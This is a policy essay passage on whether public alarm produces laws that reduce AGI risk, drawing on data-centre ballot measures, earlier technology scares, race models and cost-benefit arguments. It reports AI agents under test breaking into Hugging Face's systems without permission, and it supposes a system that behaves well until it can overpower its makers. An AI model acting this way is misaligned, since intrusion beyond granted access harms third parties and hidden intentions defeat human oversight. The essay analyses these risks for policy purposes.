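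The fourth premise is that a law passed because of public pressure will lower AGI risk. A law aimed at something else will do that only by luck, so the premise depends first on what that pressure leads legislators to put in the law.

### How a law can miss

A campaign can win a law and still not get what it wanted, in at least four ways:

- Substitution means that legislators regulate a harm people can see instead of the one the campaigners fear.
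- Haste means that after a focusing event, legislators pass a law before anyone has worked out what it should require or what it will cost.
- A symbolic law reassures people that the government has acted but requires little of anyone.
- An excessive law is stricter than the evidence supports.

Symbolic laws can last because public attention fades. The political scientist Murray Edelman argued in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964) that a large, unorganised public often settles for reassurance, while small organised groups keep working on the details that affect them.

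*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) offers an explanation for excessive laws. People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily they can think of an example. When a frightening story spreads, more people have an example in mind, so they worry and talk about it more, and the story spreads further. People who know little about the subject take other people's worry as evidence. Some who have doubts keep quiet because speaking up could make them look callous or paid by a company. Kuran and Sunstein called this process an availability cascade. One of their examples is Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. In 1989 a television programme linked it to cancer in children, and its maker withdrew it within months, although scientists still disagreed about the size of the risk.

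It can be hard to tell whether a public fear goes beyond the evidence, because a rule that is excessive for the whole country may be sensible for one town. Debate Arguments, a blog, reports that American data centres used 17 billion gallons of water for direct cooling in 2023. The country takes about that much from rivers, lakes and wells in a little over an hour, so the worry looks exaggerated as a national one. But Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) describes a data centre that used 29 million gallons in about fifteen months before its neighbours noticed low water pressure.

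The theory also can't show that a belief is false, because true warnings spread in the same way. Someone who thinks AGI risk is negligible will see the alarm of 2026 as a cascade, but those who take the risk seriously can answer that nobody will ever have direct evidence of human extinction in advance. Knowing how the alarm spread doesn't settle their disagreement about how to act on an unproven danger.

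### Data centres instead of models

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided local data centre measures. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 41 measures and reports that voters favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a consultancy that counted 44 successful restrictions. The most common restriction capped a site's electrical demand, typically at 25 megawatts, which is enough for an ordinary data centre but not for the huge ones AI companies want. Some measures last only 180 days. One in Kansas bans the heaviest water users for ten years, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

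The voters' reasons were mostly local. Ohio held nearly half of the votes, and WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reports that people there said they worried about electricity bills, noise, pollution, water and secretive officials. In northern Florida, a campaigner who knocked on doors heard about utility bills and data centres at almost every house, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026).

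These voters got roughly what they asked for. The measures count as substitution only for people like Barten, who want public concern about AI to lead to rules on AGI. The exit poll is similarly ambiguous because it asked about "AI and data centers" together. A voter angry about her electricity bill and one afraid of extinction could give the same answer.

Both concerns appear in the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March 2026. Sanders's office presented it as a pause in AI development for the safety of humanity (*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). The text (U.S. Senate, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026) quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI will "wipe us out". The bill would halt all building and upgrading of large AI data centres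 until Congress passed laws meeting a list of conditions. One condition is that the government must approve AI products before their release, a form of licensing that could address AGI risk directly. The others include preventing job losses, sharing AI's profits, protecting the climate and electricity customers, letting communities refuse a data centre, and creating union jobs.

The bill is better suited to its local aims than to its global one. The Secretary of Energy would have to report every three months on each data centre's water, noise, wages and cooling chemicals, but not on the models that companies train there. Companies could also keep training more capable models in their existing data centres.

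Congress didn't pass the moratorium. The Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, and passed it 62 to 33 on 19 November. The House passed it on 1 December and Trump signed it on 3 December, according to CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law* (2026). The law's main provisions, listed in Down To Earth's *US House passes bill to fast-track energy projects, limit environmental scrutiny* (2026), set a two-year timeline for major environmental reviews, give opponents 150 days to bring many kinds of lawsuit, and direct the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to make large data centres pay for the grid infrastructure they need.

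Senator Ed Markey called the permitting law a "greased-up slip n' slide" for data centres (Mother Jones, *Congress passes massive and controversial energy permitting bill*, 2026). Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, described it as a major boost for the AI boom. Voters didn't cause most of the law, because Congress had worked on faster permits for years and the House had passed a narrower version in 2025. Their anger probably helped get the rule on grid costs included. Two senators also wanted to ban data centres on public land, but the Republican majority blocked votes on their amendments (KSL, *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews*, 2026).

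The Ratepayer Protection Act, an earlier bill, is a clearer example of a symbolic measure. The House passed it by 417 to 3 in September. It required state regulators to consider making data centres above 100 megawatts pay for the grid upgrades they need, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). A regulator could hold a hearing, decide against the charge and still comply. Senator Chris Murphy called the bill "fakery", according to American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026), and Senate Democrats blocked it. The permitting law's version is stronger because it requires the federal regulator to act.

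### Do limits on data centres slow frontier AI?

Limits on data centres had probably slowed frontier AI very little by the end of 2026, though campaigners might welcome limits that did slow it, whatever the voters' reasons. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three developments, totalling 2.3 gigawatts. That is about 6 per cent of the 38 gigawatts the industry expected to come online by 2027. In Ohio, most projects with permits will go ahead despite the votes.

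Other figures look much larger, perhaps because they cover protests and withdrawn applications as well as formal bans. Local opposition blocked or delayed $130 billion worth of projects in the first quarter of 2026, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* (2026), and another $68 billion in the second. The six-month total exceeds the $156 billion for all of 2025. These figures include the full cost of projects that may only start late or move elsewhere. Large technology companies still expected to spend $745 billion on infrastructure in 2026.

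The effect could be greater from 2028. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, estimate that about three-quarters of the capacity due in 2027 in the top 20 states is already under construction, but that companies haven't started building most of the 62.2 gigawatts they plan to add in 2028. They consider a long freeze on permits in Texas the biggest threat. Before the election, Governor Greg Abbott had paused about 1,800 data centres there pending audits, and Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who beat him, had called for an immediate moratorium.

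A company that can't build a data center in one place has alternatives. OpenAI and Anthropic are looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts, some of them small enough to avoid a 25-megawatt cap. The Trump administration has offered federal land, partly to get around local opposition. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* examines whether constraints at home will push a meaningful share of frontier computing abroad. Companies face difficulties abroad too, and NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Big Tech’s Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (2026) describes setbacks for the industry in the United Arab Emirates as well as in Maine. The Sanders bill tries to prevent companies from moving abroad by banning exports of AI chips to countries without comparable laws, but the ban would not stop a country that makes its own chips.

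A shortage of computing power also wouldn't reduce all uses of it equally. A frontier developer could outbid smaller firms for space, or serve fewer customers to keep training its next model. The limits might therefore slow ordinary uses of AI more than the research that campaigners fear.

The local limits also depend on complaints that companies can fix. National Law Review advises developers that projects may do well under the new rules if they pay for their own infrastructure or generate their own power. Installing gas turbines and quieter fans may satisfy a company's neighbours, but it would not change AGI risk. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* argues that local pauses give communities time to negotiate but won't slow the national build-out. A long freeze in Texas or a national moratorium could slow frontier AI, but the measures voters passed in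 November mostly change where companies build.

### What extreme demands do for moderate ones

Supporters of a moratorium can defend demanding one even if it never passes. They hope for a radical flank effect, in which an extreme group or demand makes a moderate one look acceptable. The sociologist Herbert Haines described this effect in 1984, when he found that outside donations to moderate American civil rights groups had grown as more militant groups became prominent. Extremists can also make moderates look less acceptable if people associate the two.

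Experiments only partly support the hope that radical groups increase support for moderate ones. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. The researchers kept the description of a moderate group the same and varied the tactics and aims of a second group. Participants supported the moderates more when the second group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, because the moderates seemed less radical by comparison. Radical aims did not have this effect. The experiments therefore don't support the idea that demanding a ban on superintelligence will, by itself, make the public more favorable to audits.

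An extreme demand can still help in negotiations. *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026) found little support in Congress for the Sanders proposal at the start of July 2026. Four weeks later Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee responsible for energy, threatened a national moratorium if his party won the House and Congress didn't agree to guardrails, according to *Pallone plots data center crackdown* (Siegel, 2026). By mid-November leading House Democrats were calling for a moratorium, as *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (Times Republican, 2026) reports. Like Mactaggart's privacy initiative in California, Pallone's threat gives companies a reason to accept a milder law. But his conditions concern data centres, so a deal on them might do nothing about dangerous models.

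The moratorium was also easy for opponents to attack. Senator John Fetterman, a Democrat, agreed with a Republican cabinet member that it would amount to waving a "surrender flag" to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026). That argument would be harder to make against a rule on reporting accidents, unless voters have come to think of all AI regulation as a moratorium.

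### The break-ins of summer 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents entered real systems without permission in several other incidents that summer. Until then, campaigners had lacked a focusing event that resembled the danger they feared. This one did, on a small scale, because software had acted outside its makers' control. If public alarm can produce rules aimed at AGI risk, it should have done so after this incident.

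Some of the proposals that followed treated the incident mainly as a computer crime. Bills from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy and from Representative Lori Trahan would make operators and developers liable when their agents hack someone. Representative Josh Gottheimer's bill would have a federal agency write standards for using agents securely. Other proposals went beyond hacking. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would make developers report any loss of control and any unsafe recursive self-improvement. Representative Ted Lieu wants developers to keep the ability to shut a system down. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan was also adding audits of self-improvement to a safety bill from June. Substitution was therefore much weaker than with data centres, probably because the visible harm closely resembled the one people feared.

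The break-ins were not the only cause. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a safety bill in September. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) cites people familiar with the talks, who said the senators' main motive was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that the race to build self-improving AI could end in human extinction. If this account is right, a warning about extinction moved these senators. But the resignation came soon after the break-ins and shortly before an election, so we can't tell how much attention it would have received otherwise.

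Conditions favored a hasty law. OpenAI, whose agents had attacked Hugging Face, urged Congress to act at once and called for "a bias toward meaningful action over policy perfection". The Senate negotiators thought they could introduce a bill within days. Yet Congress had still not passed a national AI law in December. Slow procedures frustrate campaigners, but they also give legislators time to reconsider a bad draft.

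California acted faster. In September Newsom signed two laws, one on independent organisations that assess frontier models and one on a register of AI auditors. Legislators had introduced both bills in early 2025, so their content didn't come from the summer's incidents, though the incidents may have made them easier to sign. Neither law requires developers to be able to shut a model down, even though the incidents might seem to show the need for it.

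### Four earlier scares

Earlier technologies show what happened after the public had been frightened for longer. The four cases below are well known rather than typical, so they can show how laws go right or wrong, but not how often.

| Case | What people feared | What governments did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide, 1961–62 | Medicines that cause birth defects | A US law made companies prove that new drugs work, and required government approval before sale | Fewer new drugs; regulators removed many that did not work |
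| Recombinant DNA, 1974–79 | An altered germ escaping from a laboratory | Safety conditions on federal research money; some local rules; no federal law | No known outbreak; officials relaxed the rules from 1978 |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Radiation from a reactor accident | New rules on operators, control rooms and emergency plans | Safer reactors, higher costs and few new plants |
| Nuclear freeze, 1980–84 | Nuclear war | A non-binding resolution in the House of Representatives | Missile treaty with the Soviet Union in 1987 |

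Thalidomide was a sedative that caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies, mostly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had refused to approve it, so the existing law had largely protected Americans. Senator Estes Kefauver had spent years on a bill mainly about high drug prices, but it had stalled. Newspapers reported Kelsey's story in July 1962, and by October Congress had unanimously passed a version of the bill without its main price measures.

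The best-known rule in the 1962 US drug law, that a drug must work, had little to do with birth defects. That looks like substitution, but the law also required the FDA to approve a new drug before it could be sold. Until then, a company could sell a new drug if the FDA failed to object in time, so a less stubborn reviewer might have let thalidomide through. The economist Sam Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that the number of new drugs fell by more than half after 1962, and concluded that the law had cost patients more than it saved them. His critics replied that the fall had begun earlier and also occurred in other countries. Expert reviews carried out after the law passed found that many older drugs had never worked.

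The rules for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists join genetic material from different organisms, matched the fear most closely. In 1974 the researchers themselves asked colleagues to stop certain experiments, and in 1975 they met at Asilomar in California and agreed on stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of Health made similar precautions a condition of its funding. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, paused the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT while a board of residents questioned experts for several months. The board then let the work go ahead with a few extra safeguards.

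This gives some support to the first premise, because ordinary people mastered a technical dispute without panicking. It is weaker evidence that public pressure produces good law, because scientists lobbied against the bills in Congress and none passed. The danger also seems to have been smaller than many feared, so the precautions may have prevented no harm. Most of these researchers worked at universities that depended on federal grants, whereas frontier AI developers have their own money and strong commercial reasons to keep going.

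The reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania released little radiation, and most later studies found no clear effect on cancer rates nearby. A presidential commission blamed poor training, confusing control rooms and complacent regulators. The new rules dealt with these faults but also made reactors more expensive. Rules that address one danger can also increase another. In 1985 a public utility in Tennessee shut two nuclear plants under pressure from regulators and burned more coal instead. Severnini (2017), in *Impacts of nuclear plant shutdown on coal-fired power generation and infant health*, found that babies weighed less at birth in the places where coal pollution rose most.

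Critics of data-centre moratoriums often cite this history. The Washington Examiner's *We’ve seen the data center hysterics before* argues that unfounded fear stopped the United States from building reactors and is now doing the same to data centres. Fear was only part of the reason. Utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the accident because electricity demand was growing more slowly and loans had become expensive.

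The nuclear freeze movement is the closest precedent for Barten's plan, because it was a mass campaign about human survival that demanded a halt requiring a rival power's consent. It asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. About a million people demonstrated in New York in June 1982, and that November freeze measures passed in eight of the nine states that voted on them. The House passed a nonbinding freeze resolution in May 1983, but later that month it voted to fund development of the MX, a new nuclear missile. President Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states in 1984.

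Reagan nevertheless signed a treaty in 1987 that eliminated a whole class of missiles. Some historians think the movement pushed him towards negotiation. Others credit the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, or Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons. If the movement contributed, it did so by changing what a president wanted from a negotiation rather than through legislation. AI campaigners who judge their progress only by bills could miss this kind of effect.

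### If regulation is coming anyway

Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, argued in 2023 that many people who worried about AI had wrongly assumed that society would ignore the danger. He pointed to President Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety, a summit in Britain and the news coverage that followed ChatGPT. He expected governments to regulate frightening new technology without special encouragement, and to tighten the rules as the systems improved. He gave a 60 to 90 per cent chance that the United States would require sensible tests for deception in the most powerful models before 2035.

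Barnett concluded that people worried about AI should work on improving the quality of regulation instead of running broad public campaigns. His example of a bad law was the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which banned people from breaking digital locks on films and music even if they did not intend to infringe copyright. Some researchers say the law discouraged useful work on computer security. Barnett feared that hasty AI rules could similarly have serious drawbacks and reduce the risk only slightly.

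Events since 2023 support Barnett's forecast about attention. The public became alarmed, legislators of both parties proposed rules, and by late 2026 some of the proposals covered loss of control and self-improvement. But Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and Congress did not replace it with a law. The state laws also took deliberate effort, since groups worried about catastrophic risk helped write and promote several of them. Barnett's deadline is still about eight years away, so his prediction could easily come true.

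Supporters of public campaigns can reply that weak pressure produces weak rules. The state bills were usually good when first introduced. Better drafting would not have saved the outside evaluations that legislators cut from SB 53, because few voters knew about them and companies didn't want them. Experts can draft a good rule, but they still need others to press legislators to keep it.

Barnett is right that the content of a law needs deliberate work, and the data-centre votes support him on this. Strong public pressure produced dozens of rules about electricity and water, because voters cared about those issues and local campaigners had drafted rules on them. More alarm would not have turned these into rules about frontier models. But Barnett's advice to avoid broad public advocacy doesn't follow from that.

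In *The Coming AI Backlash*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that the longer legislators put off serious rules, the more pressure builds and the more likely they are to respond to a crisis with a poorly designed law, which could fail to protect people and still badly damage the industry. He expected AI to become an unavoidable political issue in 2028, but it became one in 2026. The Texas freeze fits his description fairly well, since it was sudden, covered about 1,800 projects, and requires audits that examine water, the grid and local communities rather than the AI models.

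McGuire's argument also assumes that an earlier law would have relieved the pressure, but that depends on what the law covers. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and some communities there still voted on data centres in November, unsurprisingly, since SB 53 does nothing about electricity bills. Delay can even be useful if someone uses the time to draft a bill. After the thalidomide story broke in 1962, Congress passed a detailed law in only three months because Kefauver had been working on the bill for years.

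## The case for regulating frontier AI because of AGI risk

Supporters of regulating frontier AI have to show that the risk is large enough to justify even a well-drafted law, and that developers have reasons to take too much of it. They also have to show that competition stops any one developer from slowing down alone, that society can't rely on learning from accidents, and that rules would change what developers do. Even then, the reduction in risk has to be worth the delay to useful AI.

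### The size of the risk

Every estimate of AGI risk is a judgement, because AGI has never existed and there are no outcomes to count. In the largest survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Other respondents were asked how likely this was to happen specifically because people couldn't control the AI, and their median was 10 per cent. The narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one, so the researchers probably didn't hold these numbers very firmly.

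The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) asked AI specialists and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events, how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3 per cent among the specialists and 0.38 per cent among the superforecasters. The two groups argued for months but barely changed their estimates. The superforecasters may have underestimated AI, since they also gave it only about a 2 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it won gold that year.

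Other estimates are far higher. Geoffrey Hinton's is 10 to 20 per cent, and Yudkowsky thinks extinction is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods. In 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four, according to the Associated Press, though that could include outcomes short of extinction. Informed people's estimates differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Both surveys date from before AI agents broke into real companies' systems.

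Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent is high by the usual standards of public safety. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) values an American life at about $10 million. At that value, a 0.38 per cent chance of losing all 340 million Americans is an expected loss of about 1.3 million lives, or $13 trillion, spread over the decades to 2100. A law that removed a hundredth of that risk would be worth about $130 billion before counting its costs.

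The main objection is that this arithmetic can justify almost anything, because any imagined disaster looks urgent when a made-up probability is multiplied by a large enough loss. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Yoshua Bengio argues that people should have very strong evidence before they conclude that there is nothing to worry about, because the stakes are so high and nobody knows how to make a superintelligence behave as intended. Like Goertzel and Pitt, he also points out that laws and treaties take years, so he thinks it is too risky to wait until AGI looks close.

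Bengio's rule would be too strict if it applied to every danger that someone can describe. It is more reasonable for a danger to which many specialists assign a probability of several per cent, even though they could all be wrong. The objection does show why the size of the risk isn't enough to justify a law. The law also has to reduce the risk, so even $13 trillion of expected harm doesn't justify a rule that would leave that harm unchanged.

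### Who pays when something goes wrong

Bengio thinks AI risk is an externality, a cost that falls on people outside a transaction, like the damage fossil fuel companies do to the climate. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a project with an expected profit of $50 billion and a 1 per cent chance of doing $20 trillion of damage. The owners can lose no more than the company, so their expected loss is $10 billion and they go ahead. Society's expected loss is $200 billion, four times the expected profit.

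Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, include this gap in a model of how an economy adopts a risky new technology. In the model, firms that bear only part of the damage adopt the technology too early. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, because the uses that do the most harm to society aren't always the ones that harm the firm using it. The paper's example is AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform.

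Liability could correct some of this, but it works badly when the harm exceeds a company's entire value, and it cannot work after a disaster that leaves nobody to bring a lawsuit.

Sceptics treat extinction as a special case because a developer who destroys the world dies too, but an executive who weighs her own life against a fortune and a place in history is counting only one of about eight billion deaths. She may also hope that AI will let her live much longer. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised to find that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk, because they gain if AI cures ageing and lose nothing if future generations are never born. Binder warns that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the risk, because a selfish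 developer with better techniques may launch sooner.

Developers can also take too much risk without being selfish. Bengio points out that when the danger is this uncertain, a group of engineers can easily convince themselves that they will find a solution in time.

### Why one company can't easily slow down

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to show how competition can make developers careless even when they fear a disaster. Each of *n* teams has a capability between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety builds AGI first. That team succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

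A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth *se*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of disaster. It stops cutting when the gain, ε*se*/μ, equals the loss, ε/*n*. That gives a safety level of

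*s* = μ/(*en*)

or complete safety if μ is at least *en*. With two bitter rivals (*e* = 1) and μ = 1, each takes half the possible precautions and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five such teams it is 80 per cent. If the two rivals halve their enmity, both choose complete safety.

The most surprising result is that the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent when the two bitter rivals can see each other's capabilities, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead. Disclosure laws that make developers publish how capable their unreleased models are could therefore make a race more dangerous. This result gives no reason to oppose publishing safety plans.

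The model also shows why a company might want regulation that requires precautions it wouldn't take alone. If one team chooses complete safety while the other stays at one half, the careful team wins only one time in eight. If a rule requires complete safety from both, each still wins half the time and the winner always succeeds, so each team's expected payoff doubles from 0.25 to 0.5.

The danger arises even though every team in the model wants to avoid a disaster. But the results depend heavily on μ, which measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. With two bitter rivals, the danger disappears once μ reaches 2. An opponent of regulation can argue that AI companies are in this safer position because customers won't buy unreliable models, so safety work helps a company compete. That is plausible for faults that customers notice, but less so for a rare failure that shows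 up only in a far more capable system. The model also assumes that the winner takes everything, which may not be true of companies that overtake one another every few months.

### Promises and pauses in 2026

Anthropic once promised to pause training under certain conditions, which the model predicts companies won't do. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the commitment was part of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which set capability levels and the safeguards each level required. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that if an AI model reached a certain threshold, Anthropic would stop training it unless the company could be certain that it would be safe. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that contains no such promise.

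Anthropic's reasons for dropping its pause promise closely match the race model. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the new policy's argument that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Firstpost reports that Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The contents page of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists industry-wide recommendations first and includes an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

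A company that drops a burdensome promise has an interest in saying that it had no choice. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that Anthropic has replaced hard commitments with arguments that Anthropic itself finds reasonable, though he prefers that it drop the commitments openly rather than break them quietly. One participant in the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the old policy bound the company. A promise that a company can withdraw isn't much protection, whether competition forced Anthropic to withdraw this one or only gave it an excuse.

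Yet companies did pause some training that summer. In August OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until the 28th, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes pausing some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI went further. It paused training of its most capable models and promised to resume only when it had more safeguards.

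These pauses are evidence against the strongest version of the race argument, which says that no company can ever stop. They are weaker evidence that companies will stop when it matters, because they followed incidents that had embarrassed the companies involved, each company chose what to halt, and the pauses with known end dates lasted only weeks. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes a leading developer that uses up its lead on extra precautions. He likes this kind of pause because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. That also means it can't last longer than the lead, which he puts at a few months.

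In September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, an industry agreement on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk agreed with Amodei, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Admitting evaluators was the step least likely to make Anthropic fall behind its competitors. Amodei asked for an agreement with those competitors on pace, as we would expect from the model. Such an agreement may need the government's help, because companies that jointly limit what they produce can break competition law.

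Later that month Amodei, Altman and Musk joined the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia in signing the White House Accord, Trump's voluntary agreement with the industry. According to the Associated Press, it provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety and does not rule out later regulation. Trump calls this approach "self-policing".

The accord solves the problem of who goes first, because the main American rivals accepted the same text at the same time. Audits could also build some trust between them, which lowers enmity in the race model. But a company that breaks its commitments faces no penalty, so it has as much to gain from cutting corners as before. The best argument for starting with a voluntary accord is that legislators can learn which audits work before making them compulsory, provided someone publishes the results, including the failures.

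### Mistakes nobody can correct

Societies usually make technology safe by learning from accidents. Cars, aircraft and medicines all injured people before anyone wrote good rules for them. This method works only if people survive the accident and can still correct the mistake, and they could not correct it if an AI system took control and kept it.

Acemoglu and Lensman's model shows how being unable to abandon a technology affects how quickly it should be adopted, even if people would survive the disasters it might cause. Every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that grows faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, in which case some of the sectors that adopted it can't switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely.

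In their main example, the initial chance of disaster is 20 per cent, the disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive, and half the sectors using the technology cannot stop using it afterwards. Twenty years without a disaster would lower the estimated chance from 20 to about 8 per cent. The best plan is to start with the sectors where the damage would be smallest and add others as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8 per cent.

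In the model, a better technology should spread more slowly for two reasons. The damage it can do grows with its power, and fast growth makes the distant future so valuable that a permanent disaster would do far more harm than a few years' delay. If the damage is smaller than the technology's benefits, the result reverses, and faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

Two features of the model limit how well it applies to AGI. First, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate no matter how little they use the technology. They accept that early experiments might be worthwhile if people learn mainly by using it, because waiting would then teach them less. Second, the model is about using a technology, while AGI risk may begin earlier, when a company trains or tests a system. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were still being tested. The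 model is therefore a stronger argument for caution about where businesses and governments use AI than for a halt to research.

Some people who expect AI to improve gradually reply that small failures will come before large ones, so society can learn from accidents. The summer's break-ins are evidence for this, since they did limited damage and changed how companies behaved. But a warning helps less if the later danger works differently. A system might also behave well until it was able to overpower its makers, in which case years without serious accidents would be poor evidence of safety.

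A ban could also be hard to undo. Bostrom worries that a short moratorium might become permanent, and people who die waiting for a cure cannot be brought back. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to avoid regulating too much as well as too little.

### Whether rules change what developers do

Rules change how companies behave. Gans (2024) cites research by Galasso and Luo on medical implants, which found that patenting fell by 35 per cent after the courts seemed likely to widen liability for faulty products. The number of new medicines also fell sharply after the American drug law of 1962. But the drop in implant patents doesn't show that the implants companies gave up were the dangerous ones.

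With AI, it is hard to know what to require. Bengio says that nobody has a reliable way to control even current advanced systems. A law can require companies to test their models, protect them from theft and keep the ability to shut them down, but not to use a control method that nobody has invented. Where the known precautions aren't enough, only a rule that makes developers wait would help.

Acemoglu and Lensman compare several kinds of rule. A tax on using the technology, set separately for each sector, could make firms adopt it at the best time, but the government would have to know how much damage each sector might do. A single tax can slow adoption in every sector, but it can't change which sectors go first. A third rule lets low-risk sectors adopt freely while the others wait. They prove that some version of this rule is better than no rule, but a legislature might not find that version.

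### What delay costs

Opponents of a pause often say that delay kills people, because AI may cure diseases. Jones models the trade-off between such benefits and the risk of extinction. In the simpler version of his model, society chooses how long to run an advanced AI. Each year of use raises people's consumption by 10 per cent and carries a small chance of killing everyone. Society should stop once people value a year of life too highly to justify the risk.

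Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. If the yearly risk is 1 per cent, the AI is worth running until that ratio reaches ten (10 per cent growth divided by 1 per cent risk). If the risk is 2 per cent, the limit is five, which the ratio already exceeds, so society should never run the AI.

If the AI carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction each year, how long society should run it depends on how quickly people lose interest in extra wealth, which economists describe with a number, γ. When γ is 1, doubling a person's income is worth the same however rich she already is, and society should run the AI for 40 years. People end up 55 times richer, but the chance of extinction is one in three. When γ is 2, being richer soon stops mattering much, and society should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4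 per cent.

In a second version, society decides once whether to use the AI and takes the whole risk at that moment. The table gives the highest chance of extinction that would be worth accepting.

| How quickly extra wealth loses its value | AI brings 10% growth | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ just above 1) | 35% | 57% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 29% |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% |

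Longer life makes such a difference because extra years don't lose value the way extra wealth does. If γ is 2, someone who accepts the researchers' estimate of 5 to 10 per cent should refuse an AI that only makes people richer, but accept one that doubles their lifespan. Someone who agrees with the superforecasters should accept either.

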